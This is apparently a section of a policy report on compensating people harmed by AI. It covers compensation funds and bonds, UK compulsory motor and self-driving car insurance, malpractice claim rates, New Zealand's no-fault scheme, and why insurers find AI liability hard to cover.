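Proposals for an AI compensation fund predate the current industry. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund to compensate for damage that no policy covered. It also suggested that manufacturers who paid into a fund might get limited liability. Two years later an expert group advising the Commission on liability for new technologies recommended funds for victims who had a valid claim but could not collect. The 2024 product liability directive left the decision on such funds to member states.

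Proposals for a bond are rarer, and most American writers on the subject prefer insurance. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires developers to post a bond or pay into a fund for victims.

The record of oil well bonds supports the objection that the sum would be too small. A bond large enough for ten serious injuries would cover very little of the harm from a disaster that hurt thousands, and legislators might treat having a bond as proof that they had dealt with the problem. This is a good reason not to rely on bonds for catastrophes, but the objection is much weaker for ordinary losses. For example, $5 million would have fully repaid the wrongly charged customers in the table.

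Small firms have a stronger objection to bonds. A bond that cost Character.AI $100,000 a year would have been a tiny expense compared with its computing bill, but the same fee could close Counterforce Health, which writes insurance appeals for free. A surety also judges whether a firm can repay it, which has little to do with whether the firm's product is safe, so a rich company with a dangerous chatbot would pay less than a poor one with a safe spell checker. Lawmakers could exempt low-risk products or require bonds only above a certain number of users. But exempting small firms would leave out some of the firms most likely to be judgment-proof, including Nadia's screening company, so any exemption would have to depend on what the software does as well as on the size of the firm.

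A fund puts a lighter burden on each firm but makes careful firms pay for careless ones, as Australian advisers have found. Charging riskier firms more would reduce the unfairness, but it requires a way to measure risk. Car insurers can do this from millions of past crashes, while a fund for chatbots would have only a handful of settlements to use, most of them with undisclosed terms. The fund could also be allowed to recover its payments from parent companies, founders and investors who took money out before the firm failed. In Character.AI's case, that would at least have raised the question of where the $2.7 billion went.

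## Compulsory insurance, from motor accidents to self-driving cars

Character.AI could decide how much liability insurance to buy, but Parliament has required British drivers to insure against injuring other people since 1930. Few drivers could pay for a stranger's lifetime of care out of their savings, so the law makes sure that an insurer can. Ordinary motor claims don't involve AI, but the UK has built its rules for self-driving cars on the same system.

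### How an injured cyclist gets paid

Suppose a van driver pulls out without looking and breaks Tom's leg as he cycles to work. Tom loses £6,000 in wages, and the driver has £200 in the bank. Tom uses the van's number plate to find its insurer in the industry's database of policies and claims directly against the insurer, so the driver's lack of money makes no difference to him. Morgan explains in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* that the insurer may have to pay even if it was entitled to cancel the policy, or if somebody was driving the van without permission.

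Tom still has to show that the driver was careless, but this is usually easy. Insurers settle most claims before trial, often using rules of thumb about who is to blame, and the cases that reach court rarely need expert witnesses. Compulsory insurance has also changed what counts as careless. Morgan describes how judges came to hold every driver, even a learner who could not meet it, to the standard of an experienced and skilled driver.

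In 2025, motor insurers paid out £11.9 billion on about 2.5 million claims, according to their trade association (ABI, *£11.9 billion paid out in 2025 to support motorists*). Much of that money went on repairing customers' own cars.

### Paying for drivers with no insurance

The Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), which the insurance industry funds, pays people hit by uninsured or unidentified drivers. According to MIB's *2024 Annual Report and Accounts*, it settled the claims of more than 34,000 people in 2024 and paid out over £400 million, or roughly £12,000 each. The time to settle a claim fell from 320 days to 271 during the year, whereas workers with tribunal claims can wait twice that long just for a hearing.

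Nearly two-thirds of the new claims in 2024 (14,712 of 22,918) came from victims of hit-and-run drivers. The bureau therefore pays people who can't name the person responsible, which neither the employment tribunals nor the Financial Ombudsman Service can do. A similar fund might help Nadia, who lost a flat and could not tell which of three companies was to blame. But her rejection email did not show that software was involved in the way that a broken leg and a dented bicycle show that a vehicle was.

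MIB's *Business Plan 2026* (2026) puts the 2026 levy on insurers at £533.1 million and expected claims payments, after recoveries, at £438.3 million. Spread over the 42 million policies on the bureau's database, the levy is about £13 a policy. Insured motorists bear nearly all of this. In 2024 the bureau recovered £17.8 million from uninsured drivers and its foreign counterparts, less than 5% of what it paid out.

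The cost is bearable because few British drivers are uninsured. The number of claims against them has fallen from 25,000 a year in 2004 to about 9,000. Enforcement against uninsured drivers does not depend on an injury or a complaint. In 2024 the bureau and its partners sent 961,844 letters to people who appeared to have no insurance, and 627,053 of them (65%) then corrected their records or cover. Police seized almost 160,000 uninsured cars in 2025, according to TransportXtra's *Record 160,000 uninsured cars seized in the UK* (2026).

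About 300,000 uninsured cars are still on UK roads each day. The standard penalty is £300, while the average private policy cost £564 in 2025. A driver caught once a year would therefore save £264 by not insuring, if the police didn't also seize the car. MIB wants to raise the penalty to £1,200. In the United States, where enforcement varies by state, the Insurance Research Council estimates that about one in seven drivers is uninsured. A law requiring insurance does not achieve much without a database of policies and someone to check it.

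### The insurer pays first, then pursues the maker

A self-driving car has no careless driver for Tom to blame. He would have to prove that the software was defective, as Jonas must with his insulin app, and no lawyer would hire the experts for a £6,000 claim. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* avoids this problem by making the car's insurer liable.

Suppose a driverless taxi turns into Priya on a crossing and she loses £8,000. She claims against the taxi's insurer, which must pay if the car caused the accident while driving itself. She does not have to prove a defect or find out who wrote the software. Browne (2024), then a transport minister, wrote to an MP that victims of a car with nobody in charge would not need to show that it was driving itself. If a person can also drive the car, the same insurer pays whether the person or the car was driving.

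Once a court, an arbitrator or a settlement has fixed what Priya is owed, the insurer can turn to the maker, or to anybody else who would have been liable to her. If it recovers more than it paid, the surplus goes to Priya. The Act has several exceptions, most of which fall on owners and not on strangers like her:

| Situation | Effect under the 2018 Act |
|---|---|
| The victim was partly to blame | The insurer pays a reduced sum |
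| The person in charge let the car drive itself when this was inappropriate, and that was the sole cause | That person gets nothing, but others can still claim |
| An insured person made prohibited software changes or skipped an update they should have known was critical to safety | The policy may exclude that person's own losses; the insurer pays others and may recover the money from the person responsible |
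| The accident damaged the car itself, or goods it was carrying for payment | The Act doesn't cover the damage |
| The car had no insurance | The Act gives no claim against an insurer |

Morgan criticises the Act for moving the hard questions about defects and causes from victims to insurers without answering them. But moving them gives Priya most of what she needs. An insurer with 200 claims of £5,000 over the same braking fault has £1 million at stake and can afford experts that no single victim could. Morgan also expects insurers' lawsuits to push makers to improve their cars.

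Insurers may wait years before they have enough similar claims to combine. American regulators received only 508 reports of crashes involving self-driving cars between July 2021 and December 2023, and 24 of those crashes caused injuries. Insurers in Britain must also rely on product liability rules from the EU's 1985 directive, because the stronger directive that helps Jonas came after Brexit.

The most serious gap is in the last row of the table, because an owner may let the policy lapse or fail to add self-driving cover. New Law Journal explains that the bureau's agreements with the government apply only to uninsured or untraced drivers, and a car that drives itself has no driver. Priya would have to sue the owner or the maker. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission (2022), which advise on law reform, recommended new laws for these vehicles and wanted this problem solved before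 any went into use. The bureau's plan for 2026 still lists it as an issue to settle with the government. The bureau also wants a right to recover costs from manufacturers, so that motorists' premiums don't pay for faulty software. The gap may matter little at first, because a taxi company that needs a licence is less likely to forget its insurance than a private owner.

### How much of this applies in 2026

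The 2018 Act has been in force since April 2021, but it covers only cars that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a full system for authorising self-driving cars and extends the insurance rules to them. Most of its provisions on permits for driverless passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, and limits on which cars firms may advertise as "self-driving" follow on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Much of the rest needs further regulations. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, and Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) predicts that it will come fully into force from late that year.

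No driverless passenger service had opened in Europe by October 2026, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). Uber already offers rides in London in cars running software from the British company Wayve, but the cars need a human driver because they operate under ordinary private hire licences, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026).

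People hit by one of these cars could be in a weaker position than Priya. A car that a person must monitor does not count as driving itself under the 2018 Act, so the victim has to show that someone was negligent. Morgan points out that someone who is only watching the road can't always react as quickly as someone who is driving. If the software swerves and no human could have stopped it in time, the person in the seat may not have been negligent. The victim might then have to prove a fault in the software, unless the companies chose to pay.

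### Insured doctors, and patients who never claim

Motor insurance works well partly because people know when a car has hit them. Most American doctors have malpractice insurance, and some states require it, so a patient who wins a claim can usually collect. But a patient whose treatment has gone wrong may not know whether anybody made a mistake. This evidence from medicine doesn't involve AI, but a rejected borrower is in much the same position.

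Reviewers for the Harvard Medical Practice Study read the records of a sample of about 30,000 patients hospitalized in New York State in 1984, and doctors judged whether treatment had injured them and whether it had been negligent. Localio and colleagues (1991), in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, then matched the records with the state's malpractice claims. Eight of the 280 patients with negligent injuries had filed claims. After adjusting for the sampling, the researchers estimated the claim rate at about 1.5%.

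The sample contained 47 claims, so 39 came from patients in whom the reviewers had found no negligent injury. The reviewers may have been wrong about some of these patients, since doctors often disagree about negligence and files can leave out a great deal. Many of the injuries that led to no claim were minor. But even if the true claim rate were five times higher, more than nine in ten negligently injured patients would still have made no claim.

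Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) looked at the later steps in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*. They had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. Patients received money in 73% of the 889 claims in which a medical error had caused an injury, and in 28% of the 515 in which there was an injury but no error. The system therefore sorted good claims from bad ones fairly well, though it took an average of five years from injury to conclusion. Combining the two studies gives a rough overall compensation rate:

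**1.5% who claim × 73% who are paid ≈ 1.1%**

The studies cover different places and decades, so the true figure could easily be two or three times as high, but it could not be much higher than the claim rate, however well insured the doctors were.

Getting the money to patients was also expensive. For every dollar of compensation, 54 cents went on running the system. About 35 cents of that was the patient's own lawyer's fee, which came out of the dollar, and the other 19 cents or so was the insurer's defence costs. The insurer therefore spent about $1.19 for every 65 cents the patient received, which means about 45% of the money did not reach patients.

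### New Zealand pays without asking who was at fault

New Zealand abolished most lawsuits over accidental injury in 1974. Its public Accident Compensation Corporation pays for treatment and for 80% of lost earnings after the first week, up to a limit, whoever caused the accident. In return, injured people generally can't sue for compensation. Employers, workers, motorists and taxpayers fund the scheme. The doctor who treats the injury normally files the claim, so this can happen before the patient has thought about her rights. The scheme handles around two million claims a year in a country of about five million people, and it accepts the great majority.

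If Jonas had fallen off his bicycle in Auckland and lost his €2,800 in wages evenly over four weeks, he would have received:

**3 weeks × €700 × 80% = €1,680**

He would get nothing for the bicycle, so this payment would cover 48% of his €3,500 loss, in addition to his treatment. But he would not need the app's dose history, an expert or a lawyer. A product liability claim would pay him twice as much if it succeeded.

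Claims for injuries from medical treatment are harder to decide, because the corporation has to work out whether the treatment or the illness caused the harm. It accepts only about six in ten of them. Peter Davis and colleagues found in 2002 that far fewer patients claimed for medical injury than might have qualified, even though they didn't need to sue. Patients can't claim for an injury they mistake for part of their illness.

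The scheme also separates paying victims from holding anybody to account. Patients who want a doctor's conduct examined must complain to a health commissioner. Bismark, Brennan and colleagues (2006) found that three of 850 injuries identified in hospital records had led to such a complaint. Under a scheme like this, the maker of a faulty insulin app would probably pay nothing for Jonas's wrist injury and might never learn of it.

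New Zealand's scheme would not help with most of the AI harms covered so far. It compensates physical injury and some mental injury, so it would not refund Leïla's extra interest or Nadia's rent. Extending it to financial losses would mean deciding which rejected borrowers should have got their loans, which is what already makes those claims hard.

### When insurance makes firms more careful

The usual economic case for compulsory insurance comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, who described the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a start-up with £1 million in assets sells a chatbot that has a 2% chance each year of causing £10 million of harm. A safety measure costing £50,000 a year would halve the risk. For society it is well worth buying, since it prevents an average of £100,000 of harm a year. But the start-up can't lose more than the £1 million it has:

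**1% lower risk × £1 million = £10,000 saved, at a cost of £50,000**

So the start-up does without the safety measure. If the law required £10 million of cover, the start-up would pay a premium of about £200,000, plus the insurer's costs. If the insurer could check for the safety measure, it would charge half as much to a firm that had it, and the start-up would save £100,000 by spending £50,000.

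The argument depends on the insurer being able to check how careful the start-up is. If it can't, the premium is the same either way and the start-up saves nothing by being careful. The start-up would then have even less reason to take care than before, because the insurer now bears the £1 million loss as well. Economists call this moral hazard. Shavell concluded in a 2005 paper that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe the level of care and to weaken it when they can't. Victims are paid in both cases, but there may be more of them when insurers can't observe care.

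Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, apply this reasoning to AI legal advice, which small companies can sell to thousands of people without the money to cover a systematic error. They propose insurance that pays users on preset terms, without a lawsuit, with premiums that depend on how accurate the service is. Preset payments would address one of the problems found in the malpractice studies, since users would not have to spend years in litigation, but they would still have to find out that the advice was wrong.

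Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers would make the developers of the most advanced AI models safer. There must first be a problem for insurance to correct, such as a firm that can't pay for the harm it might do, a race for market share, overoptimistic founders, or an expectation that the government will step in after a disaster. Insurers must then do enough to outweigh the moral hazard that their cover creates. They can leave part of each loss with the firm, charge riskier firms more, inspect firms, or refuse to pay when a firm breaks the terms. Whether they do so depends on the kind of risk, the customer and the competition. An insurer competing for market share may set its prices too low and assess firms with only a superficial questionnaire.

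Trout concludes that insurance is most useful against catastrophes that hurt people who aren't the firm's customers, because customers already punish firms for ordinary product failures. The proposed mandate would cover only catastrophic losses and apply to a few major developers. It would encourage a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its policyholders), and would bar developers from relying on a captive (a subsidiary that insures only its parent). Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, which did not fund the research.

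This theory is about preventing harm, and it supports a different mandate from the one most victims in the earlier cases need. Elena's daughter was a user of the product, and overcharging 3,000 customers by £900 each is not a catastrophe. To guarantee these victims payment, a mandate would have to cover ordinary losses at many small firms, which is close to the broad and shallow mandate that Trout considers worse. Legislators would have to decide whether prevention or compensation mattered more, or pass a separate rule for each.

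### Why insurers find AI hard to price

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes insurers' difficulties in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). One is that AI has no typical loss. Air Canada lost C$812 over false information from its chatbot, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake fraud, and Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion. Motor insurers can look up the average cost of a rear-end collision, but AI insurers have no comparable figure. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and acknowledged that most answers rested on opinion rather than data. Insurers often did not know whether their customers used AI.

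Another difficulty is that the losses may all occur at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a £1 million claim in a given year.

| | Claims are independent | All 1,000 use one model that fails for everybody at once |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | £10 million | £10 million |
| Chance of paying more than £20 million | Well under 1% | 1% |
| Worst plausible year | About £20 million | £1 billion |

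The fair premium is £10,000 a business in both columns, but in the second the insurer must be able to pay £1 billion. Real cases would fall somewhere between the two, since businesses use the same model for different purposes, but nobody yet knows how close they are to the second column.

CSIS also warns against expecting insurers to do too much inspection. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a reliable way to verify what customers told them about their security. If AI insurers have the same problem, Shavell's reasoning implies that compulsory AI insurance would pay victims without doing much for safety.

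### Exclusions, and what is still on sale

Until recently, most business policies covered AI by default because they did not mention it. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard policy wording for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Carrier Management, a trade magazine, describes three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, from a firm's general liability policy. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injuries and damage from products and completed work. A business with the broadest exclusion would have no general liability cover if a customer was injured after following dangerous advice from its chatbot.

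It's unclear how many businesses have one of these exclusions. CSIS cites reporting by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI, and counts over 60 insurers that filed such requests in 2026. But approval doesn't require an insurer to use the wording, and AIG said it had no plans to do so after getting approval. In July an executive at the company that produced the standard wording, who had helped draft it, told Claims Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting it. This should become clearer as businesses renew their policies.

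The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further, with an exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, an insurer might refuse a claim because the victim's lawyer blamed an algorithm. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* notes that cover often depends on how the claimant frames the case. A victim who wants an insurer to pay may therefore have a reason not to mention AI, which would make harms from AI even harder to count than they already are at the Financial Ombudsman Service.

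Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added it to seven kinds of policy, and the reinsurer Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it tested itself. These products have limits of about $25 million to $50 million per customer. Even the lower limit would have covered the $20 million in losses of the ten injured people in the Character.AI example. The largest developers need far more. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement alone.

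OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A small shop that spends £50 a month on a chatbot could therefore recover at most £600 from OpenAI, whatever the chatbot told people. If the shop's own insurer has excluded generative AI, the shop would have to compensate an injured customer largely from its own money, which might be only a few thousand pounds.

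### Attempts to make AI firms insure

The European Parliament has come closest to a general insurance requirement for AI. In October 2020 it proposed a regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems liable without proof of fault and required them to insure against that liability. They would have been liable for up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. The Commission left out both no-fault liability and compulsory insurance when it proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022, planning only to review later whether they were needed. It then withdrew the directive.

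Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's 2025 law on advanced models requires developers to hold liability insurance. The AI Act does require it for the independent bodies that certify some high-risk systems, unless their government takes on the liability. The prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as they do for nuclear power.

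The insurance mandates that already cover AI apply to particular products. Self-driving cars are the clearest case, though California lets companies that test them use a bond or their own funds instead of insurance. EU rules on medical devices require manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the firm's size. If Jonas's app counts as a medical device, its maker should have some means of paying him, even though the product liability directive doesn't require such cover.

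### A mandate needs someone to sell the cover

A rule that every firm must carry insurance becomes a ban if no insurer will sell it. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance, and in 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off that insurance from ships carrying Iranian oil. As CSIS recounts, the ships could no longer unload and Iran's exports plummeted. An AI insurance mandate could accidentally have the same effect. If a law required leading developers to hold $2 billion of cover while the market offered about $300 million, the developers would have to stop work or break the law, unless legislators lowered the requirement to what insurers would sell.

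Governments have dealt with reluctant insurers before. Most American states make motor insurers share the drivers whom no insurer would choose to cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover nuclear power on their own. Each operator must now buy $500 million of private insurance per site, all operators contribute to a common pool if an accident's damages exceed that amount, and the law caps their total liability. Britain set up a similar pool for terrorism in 1993, after bombings in London led insurers to withdraw from the market.

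CSIS recommends preparing a backstop of this kind for AI, along with a national database of incidents and independent bodies to verify firms' safety measures. It also notes that the nuclear comparison is imperfect, because the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, while thousands of businesses use AI models for purposes their insurers often can't see. A pool might therefore become practical for a few large developers long before it does for screening companies like the one that rejected Nadia.

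The exclusions in the policies would matter too. British motor law limits the exclusions an insurer can use against an injured person, so Tom gets his £6,000 even if the van's policy has restrictive small print. If an AI mandate had no such rule, a company could buy a cheap policy that excluded generative AI, show the certificate to its regulator, and still leave Elena as an unsecured creditor.
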